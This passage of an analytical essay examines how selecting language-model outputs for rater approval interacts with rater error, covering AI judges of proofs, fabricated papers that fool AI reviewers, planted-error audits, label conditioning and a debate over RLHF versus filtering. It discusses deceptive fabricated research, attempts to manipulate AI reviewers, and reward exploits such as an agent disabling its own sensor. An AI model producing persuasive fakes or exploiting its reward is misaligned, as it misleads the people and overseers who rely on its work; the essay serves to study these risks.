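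Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's users, who compare two answers to their own prompts on a public site, evidently judge differently from Community Alignment's annotators, who took part in a study of values. An approval rate measured on one group of raters therefore doesn't reliably predict another group's. The responses were ordinary chat model outputs rather than ones designed to flatter, although some of the models had already been trained on preferences.

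### Experts and AI judges reading proofs

Mathematical proofs make a better test, since experts largely agree on what counts as correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. They had the official solution where one existed and, for most of the work, an AI summary of possible weak points. They had no fixed time limit but could not spend hours on a problem. They marked about 43 percent of the proofs correct. Most of the proofs were ordinary samples, but one part of the corpus includes proofs that a model chose from several attempts, and another contains only solutions with a correct final answer.

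Two judges read about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. If each judge errs with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5 percent. This treats both kinds of mistake alike. However, a coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most came from errors in the proof that one judge had overlooked. Suppose all of them did. With 57 percent of proofs flawed, each judge would then have to approve about 9 percent of flawed proofs to produce that much disagreement, and would never reject a sound one.

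Even 9 percent may be too low, because double grading can't detect a flawed proof that fools both judges. The judges agree, so the proof enters the corpus labelled as correct. These proofs matter most to someone conditioning on approval.

Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. The other 93 percent were presented as solutions, so raters can rarely identify a failed attempt by looking for such a statement. Checking only the final answer also misses flawed solutions. On a set of problems with numerical answers, requiring a valid proof as well lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 percent and that of o3 by almost 30 percent.

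Dekoninck and colleagues also tested language models as judges on 292 proofs, 36 percent of which were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3 percent of them, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Most models were less accurate on their own proofs. For example, o3 judged 83.1 percent of all proofs correctly but only 76.9 percent of its own.

An overall accuracy like GPT-5's doesn't show how the errors divide between the two rates. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates separately for harder material. Five models attempted 272 problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses and produced more than 1,300 proofs by ordinary sampling. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A score of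 at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs in a single reading, using a rubric the experts had revised.

The table shows three of the judges. The rates for flawed proofs were measured. The last column and the shares of sound proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick passed were calculated from each judge's overall pass rate.

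| Judge | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 38% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 40% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 75% | 73% |

Overall, 68 percent of the proofs were sound. The share was 83 percent among proofs the best judge approved, but still close to 68 percent among those the most lenient judge approved. Approval by GPT-5.2 Pro multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by about 2.4. If only one proof in 1,000 were sound, as might happen with much harder problems, the same multiplier would mean that about 0.24 percent of the approved proofs were sound.

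These judges are about a year old, and current models would probably do better on the same proofs, but users will also ask current models for harder proofs. Compared with the experts, the judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where proofs often require constructing something new and where several of the writers did worst. In complex analysis, some judges were stricter than the experts, marking down proofs that left out steps a specialist would take for granted. A rate averaged over all of mathematics would therefore mislead a user who cares about one field.

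A more detailed rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts, which was 0.67 instead of 0.69. *QEDBENCH* uses its human experts as the ground truth, so it can't measure how often they were fooled.

Some judges are too lenient. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examines an AI grader called ProofGrader, which scored 10.8 percent of solutions more than a point higher than experts did and 12.2 percent more than a point lower. These errors nearly cancel on average, but not for someone who keeps only the approved proofs, because harsh grading shrinks that set without removing the bad proofs that generous grading let in. When a proof rested on a false claim, ProofGrader often treated the fault as a missing justification and gave partial credit, even though the false claim invalidated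 the whole method.

### Fabricated papers

Research papers are closer than proofs to what a user of conditioning might want, and they are harder to judge. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine learning papers about experiments that never took place, so the papers are known to be bad. GPT-5 used five techniques, separately and all together: claiming spectacular gains, comparing only against weak competing methods, adding elaborate statistics, polishing the presentation, and hiding a gap in a proof. The only reviewers were three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which read each paper once and could not run code or look anything up.

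Jiang and colleagues set a realistic cutoff by running the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to a 2025 conference and choosing the score that gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's 31.73 percent. At that cutoff, the reviewers accepted between 32 and 67 percent of the fabricated papers, depending on the technique. Spectacular gains got the most papers accepted and selective comparisons the fewest. At a looser cutoff, where human reviewers would have accepted at least half of the real papers scoring above it, the reviewers accepted 49 to 82 percent of the fabricated papers.

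The comparison with real papers matters more than the headline figure. If reviewers accept a third of real submissions and two thirds of fabricated ones, acceptance halves the odds that a paper is real. Approval would then be worse than no information, at least against this kind of fake. But many of the real submissions were presumably weak, and the reviewers may have accepted the good ones more than a third of the time.

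Depending on the technique, at least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31 to 52 percent of the fabricated papers, yet many of those reviews still gave a score high enough for acceptance. When Jiang and colleagues asked o3 only whether a paper was fabricated, without asking for a review, it flagged 98 percent of the fabricated papers but also 84 percent of the real ones.

The fabricated papers were written under an instruction to deceive, without selection or training against the reviewers, so they don't show how often a model asked for an excellent paper would invent its results. They do show how often the reviewers approve such papers, and a predictor that has read fraudulent research could write one without being told to deceive.

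The Agents4Science conference offers a less artificial case, since it invited papers written by AI systems. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three AI reviewers screened the submissions, and human experts read the 79 that passed without seeing the AI reviews. A separate check found no invented references in about 44 percent of submissions, and at least one suspect reference in each of the others. Two papers contained attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organizers accepted neither. These figures show that a serious fault was common among submissions, but not how many faulty papers the reviewers approved.

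### Whether persuasive output is less accurate

If persuasive texts were less accurate even before selection, conditioning on approval would start from a worse position. The experiments above give only indirect evidence of this. In Wen and colleagues' study, approval and accuracy diverged during training, but the replication suggests that the faulty set-up caused much of the divergence. In *BadScientist*, the writer had no true results to report, so any gain in persuasiveness made a false paper more convincing.

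For ordinary samples, Gonzalez and colleagues found that two of the more lenient judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, slightly favored proofs with dense mathematical typesetting, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. Typesetting can thus slightly sway a weak judge regardless of a proof's quality, but this doesn't mean that well-typeset proofs are more often wrong. Settling how persuasiveness relates to accuracy would require scoring the two separately in ordinary samples, preferably with raters who don't know the subject. Until then, it seems safer to assume no fixed relation between them and to expect only the negative correlation that selection creates.

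### Planting errors to test one's own raters

Approval rates vary so much between raters and subjects that a user should measure them for the specific raters and kind of text involved. The usual method is to take a good text, plant an error in it and see which raters notice.

Human reviewers do badly on such tests. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a trial, published in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, that put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. More than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, took part, and 418 to 522 of them read each paper. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI systems, reports that reviewers in controlled trials usually find a quarter to a third of planted errors, and that training them helped little.

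Some AI reviewers now do much worse than this, and others do much better. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several on 115 papers with one planted logical error each, and the best mentioned the error in 27 percent of its reviews. In some of the failures, the system had written the error down in its working notes but left it out of the review.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful model for designing one's own test. It used 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the tested models' training data. Each paper had a clean copy and three altered ones. An altered copy contained up to four errors, with at most one each in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general content. The 357 errors came in three grades. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might be an equation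 whose two sides have different units. The clean copies showed how often a reviewer objected to something correct.

Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. Long, detailed instructions raised Claude to 53.3 percent and Gemini to 37.3 percent but hardly changed GPT-5.5's result. Two small open models trained on conference reviews found almost nothing, even in machine learning papers. For most systems, less than 10 percent of the objections to clean copies were false. Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, found 46.7 percent of them, and no other system found more than 26.7 percent.

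A user can adapt this design by recording only whether raters approve a text, instead of counting the errors they mention as these benchmarks do, because conditioning depends on the verdict. The reviewers in *BadScientist* raised doubts and accepted the paper anyway, and a human rater may do the same. Raters should receive clean and altered copies with their usual time and tools and no hint that they are being tested, and no rater should see both versions of a text. The approval rate for clean copies estimates P(approved | good), and the rate for altered copies estimates P(approved | bad) for errors of that kind.

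This measurement takes larger samples than one might expect. If raters approve five of 100 altered texts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11 percent, and the estimated odds of good work vary sevenfold across that range. If they approve none of n altered texts, the rate is probably below 3/n, so supporting a claim of less than 1 percent takes about 300 altered texts with no approvals.

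Several raters should also read each altered text, because one reading per text can't show whether raters make the same mistakes. If each flawed text fools 40 percent of raters, requiring approval from two raters lowers the false approval rate from 40 percent to 16 percent. But if 40 percent of flawed texts fool every rater and the rest fool none, the rate stays at 40 percent.

Such a test covers only the errors somebody thought to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran them through eleven AI review systems. The first set of errors was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made harder ones, often by deleting something. In the final version, the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. One was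 a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Running the same model three times turned up no new errors.

A test that used only planted errors would have missed that weakness. Litvak also spread the planted errors evenly across a list of categories, and nobody knows how often each category occurs in real papers. One possible correction is to run the reviewers on unaltered papers, count the errors they find in each category, and divide by the share of planted errors they caught in that category. If they find ten real errors in a category where they catch 10 percent, there were probably about a hundred. Litvak points out that this fails for categories where the reviewers catch no errors, because the calculation would divide zero by zero.

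Selecting for approval makes the kinds of error missing from the test more important than their frequency suggests. Suppose 90 percent of bad texts contain a familiar kind of error, which raters miss 5 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent contain a kind that nobody planted in the test, which raters miss 90 percent of the time. The test would give a false approval rate of 5 percent, while the true rate would be 13.5 percent. Two thirds of the approved bad texts would contain the kind of error that the test left out.

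Adding more categories helps only with errors that the person planting them can recognize. In 1847, a colleague of Cauchy and Lamé who shared their mistaken assumption about prime factors could not have planted that error in a test, because he would have thought the step was correct. A user can partly make up for this by including texts whose faults were found only after experts had approved them, such as proofs later shown to be wrong, provided the raters don't already know about the faults. This still leaves out errors that nobody has found.

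## Getting a model to condition on a rating

Raters' approval rates predict what a model will return only if the model conditions on those raters' verdict. To condition on it, a user can state the rating in a prompt, ask a model trained on rated texts for text with a given rating, or draw samples and keep the ones raters approve, but only the last method is sure to use the raters' actual verdict.

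### Stating the rating in a prompt

A prompt that begins "Experts rated this proof excellent" conditions on a document containing that sentence. It multiplies the odds that the rest of the document is good by

P(sentence | good) / P(sentence | bad),

where both probabilities describe the text the model learned from. Excellent proofs seldom announce that experts admired them, while advertisements and stories about geniuses do this all the time. If the sentence is equally common in good and bad documents, it carries no information about quality. If it is twice as common in bad ones, it halves the odds.

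*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on how language models treat characters, calls it flattery to describe a character as someone likely to answer well. Introducing the character as smart and honest, with an encyclopedia to hand, helps because characters described that way tend to give correct answers in real text. Giving the character an IQ of 9000 makes the answers worse because it suggests fiction, where supposed geniuses make foolish mistakes when the plot requires them. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because that claim is part of the same text and no more trustworthy than the rest.

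Hubinger and colleagues saw something similar with dates. A GPT-3.5 model often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. They also warn that a very improbable claim may make the text look like a prompt written to extract an answer. The most likely continuation could then be more of the prompt.

Today's assistants are harder to analyze because they are trained to follow instructions and may treat praise as a request. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) told six models that they were world-class experts and gave them 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each. No expert description reliably improved any model's accuracy on these questions. On a second set of 300 questions, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, by up to about nine percentage points. Describing the model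 as a layperson or a toddler often lowered accuracy. Perhaps assistants already answer about as well as they can, so a prompt can more easily lower their accuracy than raise it.

Praise does change how the answers look. For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions and had another model grade the answers on a five-point scale. Giving the model a well-matched expert role raised its score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered its score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed, but the answers became longer, with more caveats and specialist terms.

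In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), changing "skilled" to "world-class" in a prompt produced the preferred text in 61 percent of comparisons. The figure was 74 percent for essays and 54 percent for translations. These experiments used different models and tasks, but they suggest that praise can raise approval without improving accuracy.

They also describe the author instead of announcing a rating. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a stated rating directly in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. They told an ordinary instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which critique to expect for its answer to a mathematics problem. Telling it to expect praise did not improve the model's accuracy. It solved 76.2 percent of the problems when the critique was full of praise and 77.4 percent when the critique called the answer incoherent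 and incomplete.

### Training on real labels

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula that explains why a label can succeed where a claim fails. Let f be some hidden property of a document, such as whether it comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer f from the text so far, so its prediction is

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, f) × P(f | text),

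where the sum runs over the possible values of f. Whoever writes the text controls the last factor, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the whole prediction. If developers supply f as an input during training, the model predicts from P(next token | text, f) and has nothing to infer. With a rating as f, the user sets the quality level instead of offering evidence for it.

In 2022, Lu, Welleck and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, a small early language model, in *Quark*. They sampled continuations, scored them for toxicity with an automatic service, sorted them into five equal groups by score, and put a token naming the group in front of each one. They trained the model on these examples, then prompted it with the token for the least toxic group. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52 to 3.5 percent. The same service scored both the training examples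 and the results, so this figure measures the service's approval. Human judges also saw an improvement, though a less dramatic one. They found Quark's text less toxic in 21 percent of comparisons and the original model's less toxic in 7 percent.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels from the start of training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They placed a token for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line of 3.3 billion tokens of text, depending on whether an automatic score passed a threshold. Prompting the model with the "good" token lowered the average toxicity score of its output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Despite the title, the ratings came from a classifier rather than people. Where the classifier was wrong, the model learned the error as part of what "good" means.

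Labels now appear in much larger training runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, was trained on documents that each began with a line stating the type of content, language, domain and source. These labels describe the kind of text but not its quality. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also tested quality scores, and found that fine-grained labels sped up training while coarse ones made no noticeable difference.

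*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compares a model trained on documents that begin with their web addresses to one trained without the addresses. Starting the output with Wikipedia's address made both models' text less toxic, but the effect was larger in the model trained with addresses. Hubinger and colleagues recommend using only genuine labels of this kind in the training data, because false ones could teach the model to give the labels less weight.

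The position of the label matters too. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) puts a safety verdict after each segment of text, so the model learns P(label | text) and can rate what it has just written. Requesting text with a given rating requires P(text | label), so the label has to come first. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. It inserts a warning token throughout unsafe passages during training, then steers generation away from continuations likely to produce that token.

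A label in front of a text can lose its influence if the text conflicts with it. Castillo and colleagues therefore gave their model a separate input for labels, which the text can't alter. The labels come from a set of 844 features of the upcoming passage. Their three-billion-parameter model kept following these labels under adversarial prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable models. However, the features describe content, and nobody has shown that an expert's rating of a research plan would work as well in that input.

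Luo and colleagues come closest to training on expert approval. A base model answered mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano wrote a short critique of each answer, and the model then learned to produce the answer when given the problem and the critique. With perfect training, this gives

P(answer | problem, critique) ∝ P(answer | problem) × P(critique | problem, answer),

which is the rule for conditioning on approval with a written critique in place of a yes or no. Requesting a wholly positive critique gave 68.5 percent correct answers, and requesting a wholly negative one gave 17.1 percent. The base model had scored 63.8 percent. The model had clearly learned what the critiques meant, but asking for praise gained only about five points.

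This is not exact conditioning on the base distribution, for two reasons. First, Luo and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each problem, so the model trained on equal numbers of each instead of the proportions the base model produces. Second, the formula holds only for critiques that could have occurred in the data. If a user requests a rating higher than any the model has seen, the result depends on how the model extrapolates. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

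### Filtering

With filtering, the raters read the actual text. The chance that the model produces a particular text and raters approve it can be written in two ways:

P(text) × P(approved | text) = P(approved) × P(text | approved).

Dividing by P(approved) gives

P(text | approved) = P(text) P(approved | text) / P(approved).

If we draw samples from the model until raters approve one, the approved sample follows P(text | approved) exactly. On each draw, the probability that a given text appears and raters approve it is P(text) P(approved | text), and the probability that they approve the draw, whatever the text, is P(approved). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability that the approved sample is the given text.

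The expected number of draws, N, depends on P(approved), or p for short. The user always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The actual number varies a good deal, and when p is small, there is about a 37 percent chance that 1/p draws produce no approved output.

In the earlier example with one excellent text in 1,000, about 1.1 percent of texts receive one approval, so getting an approved text takes about 91 draws. Requiring three independent approvals raises this to about 1,250. For the famous open problem, a real solution had a probability of one in a billion. Getting a text with three approvals there takes about 580,000 draws, and getting a real solution with three approvals takes about 1.4 billion.

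No panel of experts will read 580,000 proofs, so in practice a learned score filters out most of the samples first. The condition then becomes approval by both the score and the experts. If the score passes 90 percent of persuasive fakes but only 45 percent of good texts, it halves the ratio of good texts to persuasive fakes before the experts read any of them.

The sampling method can also change the condition. Lu et al. and Korbak et al. used a common setting that, at each step, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability. An unusual but correct step in a proof may then have no chance of appearing, and filtering the samples afterward cannot recover it.

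### When the rating depends on luck

Even a model that learns the conditional distribution perfectly can choose bad actions. This problem is well known from the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method for training agents on records of past behavior. Each record lists what the agent observed, what it did and how much reward followed. The model learns to predict actions from the observations and the reward, and the user then asks it for actions that go with a high reward.

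Suppose the records contain two choices. One always gives a reward of 5, and the other gives 10 with a probability of 10 percent and otherwise nothing. Every record with a reward of 10 comes from the gamble, so a model conditioned on 10 always gambles and gets an average reward of 1. If the user asked for 5 instead, the model would take the sure choice and get 5 every time.

More data can't fix this, because the model correctly predicts that people who received a 10 gambled. The mistake is to treat what they did as advice on how to get a 10.

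*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a similar test with one safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. Among the records with a reward of 1, a third came from a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. Copying the actions in those records gives an average reward of −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17. A trained Decision Transformer did about as badly, averaging −0.02 when the safe action would have given it 1.

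They also proved that, with unlimited data, an agent can reliably reach a goal by conditioning on it only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A reward of 10 does not meet this condition because getting it means the gamble succeeded.

Rater error has the same effect when the "action" is a text and the "reward" is a rating. Suppose a careful research plan always gets 7 out of 10, while a flashy one gets 10 from one rater in ten and 2 from everyone else. Only flashy plans get a 10, so conditioning on a 10 returns a flashy plan, which a new rater will give 2.8 on average. Filtering has the same problem, because the plan it returns received its 10 from an unusual rater.

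Paster and colleagues remedy this by conditioning on an average that luck can't affect. A neural network sorts the records into groups, and its training penalizes any grouping that helps predict how the environment will respond. A second network estimates the average reward in each group, and the agent learns from these averages instead of the individual rewards. On the gambling task, the agent earned the full 1. In Connect Four against an opponent who played partly at random, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the Decision Transformer.

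Several raters could read each text, and their average rating could be its label. The careful plan would then get 7 and the flashy one about 2.8, so a request for the highest label would return the careful plan. Averaging helps with mistakes that vary from rater to rater, but not with a persuasive fake, because raters tend to make the same mistake about it.

### What counts as a high rating

"Condition on a high rating" can mean several things. Sam Marks's essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* distinguishes three of them for agents that learn from their own behavior.

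The user can condition the model on a fixed target, such as a score of 100. The model then resembles a satisficer, a system that aims for a good enough result. Once most outputs reach the target, conditioning on it creates no further pressure to improve them.

A second option, which Marks preferred, is to aim for a percentile, such as the top 5 percent of scores seen so far. This is a form of quantilizer, and the target rises as the scores do.

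The last option gives every output some chance but favors higher scores, for example by multiplying each output's probability by e raised to its score. Marks was more nervous about this option, which is closely related to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose one text in a million scores 20 points above all the others. Its weight grows by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so it makes up 99.8 percent of outputs. Keeping only the top 5 percent of outputs would raise its share to only one in 50,000.

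### Feeding accepted texts back into training

The difference between a percentile and a strong upward bias shrinks if the user repeats the selection. Suppose a model's outputs have fixed scores, and the user keeps the top 10 percent and retrains the model to reproduce their distribution exactly. The top 10 percent of the new model's outputs are then the top 1 percent of the original's. After k rounds, the model produces only the top 10⁻ᵏ fraction of the original distribution.

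Six rounds therefore select as strongly as a filter that keeps one text in a million, and they move the distribution by about 13.8 nats. Yet each round takes only about ten draws for every text kept. A user who looks at one round at a time may not notice how far the distribution has moved.

Repeating a simple yes-or-no approval has a different effect. If raters approve a text with probability a, and the model refits exactly to what they approve, then after k rounds its probability is proportional to

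P(text) × aᵏ.

This is the same as requiring k independent approvals. If raters approve good texts and fakes equally often, the ratio of good texts to fakes doesn't change. But even a small difference in approval rates can decide the outcome over many rounds. Suppose raters approve 95 percent of fakes and 90 percent of good texts. Each round then multiplies the ratio of good texts to fakes by 0.947. A ratio of ten to one at the start falls to 3.4 to one after 20 rounds and to about one to one after 43.

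Real loops are more complicated. Quark repeatedly samples from the best group, then scores and sorts the samples, but it also keeps old samples, trains on the worse groups, and penalizes departures from the original model, all of which slow the selection. A retrained model may also generalize from the accepted texts and write texts the original would almost never have produced, which filtering alone can't achieve.

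Luo and colleagues had a model repeatedly generate answers under positive critiques, receive new critiques from GPT-5-nano, and train on the results. Some of the positive critiques used to generate answers praised concision, so the model wrote shorter answers. The new critiques praised those answers for being short, and further training shortened them again. The critiques praised other qualities too, but the model could easily make its answers shorter. Length fell steadily and training became unstable. When Luo and colleagues removed the critiques that mentioned length, answers grew longer instead.

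The ratings cause these effects. A commenter on Marks's essay pointed out that if a model trains on its own samples without any outside selection, the updates cancel out on average.

### How fast a rare deception would spread

Marks hoped that such a loop would give people time to intervene. If an agent stumbled on a deceptive strategy that earned a very high reward, the strategy would at first be rare in its record of past behavior, and the agent would keep imitating more common ones. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a capable model learns how its environment works and may need only one success to change its behavior completely.

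Marks answered with the example of an agent that has a record of 10,000 attempts and aims for the top 5 percent, or 500 attempts. One of those 500 exploited a flaw in the reward. A model that exploited the flaw every time would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely.

The commenter replied that one extreme reward also changes what counts as a high reward. If scores had clustered around 100 and one attempt earned 10,000, a sensible learner would revise its estimate of the whole range and aim much higher. Marks objected that in this design the program, not the learner, sets the target, using the stored record. The model learns to act like past attempts with that score rather than to get the score by any means available. The commenter also thought that "probably" was too weak for a safety argument.

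Marks seems right that one success wouldn't take over at once in the percentile version Marks described, but the delay may be short. Suppose each round replaces the whole record with 10,000 new attempts, and the model imitates the top 500 exactly. One exploit makes up a 500th of what the model imitates, so the next record contains about 20. All 20 are in the new top 500, which leads to about 400 in the second round and 8,000 in the third. With a strong upward bias, an outlier of this size could dominate after one round, and Marks accepted that this version was less safe.

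Marks suggested always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human examples. In the same calculation, this slows the exploit's growth from a factor of 20 per round to about ten. After three rounds, the exploit makes up about 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts instead of 8,000. One round later it reaches about 5,000, the most it can reach while half the training data is human. The human examples therefore limit the exploit's share but only briefly delay its spread, because the selection still favors the exploit whenever it appears.

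The extra time helps only if reviewers can recognize the exploit. Without the human examples, someone who checks 100 random attempts per round has about an 18 percent chance of seeing the exploit when 20 of 10,000 attempts use it, and a 98 percent chance when 400 do. That is probably soon enough to catch a visible trick, such as an agent disabling its own sensor, but a reviewer may read a persuasive fake and approve it.

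## Choosing between conditioning on approval and training for it

A filter leaves the model unchanged and discards many texts for each one it keeps. Reinforcement learning on the same ratings changes the model so that raters would approve most of what it writes without a filter. Training therefore takes less compute for anyone who needs many texts, but people often expect it to fail worse when the raters are wrong. In theory, the two methods can give the same result, including the same faults, so any difference has to come from how practice departs from the theory.

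### Two routes to the same distribution

Plain reinforcement learning looks for the distribution over texts with the highest average reward. The best distribution puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or shares it among the texts that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". It would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

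Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base distribution and maximize

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q, p),

where E_q is the average over texts drawn from q, and β is the price of each nat. To find the best q, define

p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β [log p*(x) − log p(x) + log Z].

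KL(q, p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over texts drawn from q. When we put both expressions into the objective, the log p(x) terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β KL(q, p*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the optimum. The result was already known in control theory, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof.

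Now let the reward be the logarithm of the chance that raters approve, r(x) = log P(approved | x), and set β to 1. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so

p*(x) = p(x) P(approved | x) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of p(x) P(approved | x) over all texts, which is P(approved). The optimum is therefore P(x | approved), the distribution that a filter samples from. Korbak and colleagues derive this in an appendix, with "not offensive" as the example condition.

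They conclude that filtering and penalized reinforcement learning both approximate the same target distribution. Filtering draws samples from it, while training moves the model's weights towards it. A developer can go wrong by choosing a bad target or by failing to reach a good one. Outputs that win approval without being good come from a bad target, so both methods are prone to them.

Other values of β also have a simple meaning. With the same reward, exp(r(x)/β) is P(approved | x) raised to the power 1/β, so setting β to one third has the same effect as requiring three independent approvals. Take the earlier example, with one excellent text in 1,000 and one persuasive fake in 10,000, but let raters approve 95 percent of fakes and only 90 percent of excellent texts. They still approve 1 percent of ordinary texts. The optimum is then:

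| β | Excellent | Persuasive fakes | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 0.9% | 90.9% |
| 1/3 | 89.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| 1/10 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 0% |
| 1/100 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Weakening the penalty first removes the ordinary texts, as the user wants. Weakening it further only magnifies the raters' slight preference for fakes, much as many rounds of retraining on accepted texts do. With no penalty, the optimum contains only fakes, even though excellent texts were ten times as common in the base distribution. Calling both procedures "training on approval" hides this difference.

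Ordinary RLHF departs from the theory in another way, because its reward is usually not the logarithm of an approval rate. Developers commonly train the reward model on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which Aouad and colleagues also use for noisy preferences. In its simplest form, the chance that a rater prefers text i to text j is

1 / [1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))].

The difference in reward is then the logarithm of the odds of winning, which has no upper limit. Suppose raters prefer one text to a fixed reference text 99 percent of the time, and a second text 99.9 percent of the time. Conditioning on a win multiplies the probabilities of the two texts by almost the same factor, while training to the optimum with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by about ten. A developer who wants the equivalent of conditioning could instead use the logarithm of the probability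 of beating the reference as the reward, which never rises above zero.

### The argument about broken correlations

In December 2022, Buck Shlegeris wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* that RLHF did not seem worse than prompting or filtering for making a model useful. The commenter davidad replied with a four-step argument. Human feedback is systematically wrong, for example when raters prefer an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In internet text, the features that raters look for, such as seeming well reasoned, tend to accompany the features they want, such as being coherent, and a model trained to predict text keeps some of these correlations. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model to break the correlations in favor of whatever raters look for. Filtering chooses among texts that the model already writes, so the correlations survive.

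Shlegeris accepted the claims about human feedback and prediction but was unsure of those about reinforcement learning and filtering. Training with a KL penalty leads to the reweighted base distribution derived above, and Shlegeris saw no general reason for that to go wrong more than best-of-n does. Shlegeris clarified in a later reply that the two methods may give different outputs, but that determining which is worse at a given score requires assumptions about the joint distribution of the raters' score and the true utility.

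davidad had thought that the only KL penalty in RLHF was the one that the usual training algorithm, PPO, uses to keep each step small. Learning about the penalty for leaving the original model made davidad feel slightly better about RLHF, but not much. With too small a penalty, the correlations get no protection, and with too large a one, the model hardly responds to feedback. Davidad also worried that the model might collapse onto a few outputs before the penalty had any effect. Another commenter, LawrenceC, replied that the remedy for that was a larger penalty, and that conditioning on a sufficiently high score leads to the same problems.

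Erik Jenner asked whether the argument held when both methods reach the same score. Perhaps filtering only seems safer because nobody filters hard enough to match a trained model. davidad expected that some answers get the highest possible approval and are also as useful as possible, so selecting for approval need not exclude useful answers. But conditioning will still return mostly fakes if equally approved fakes are much more common. Jenner suggested this might happen because raters may prefer simple answers, which they feel surer about judging, while the simplest convincing answer tends to be false.

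Rohin Shah thought conditioning might even be the worse method at the extremes. Training can change how the model produces its answers, while conditioning can reach a high score only by picking more and more unusual outputs.

### When score and quality rise together

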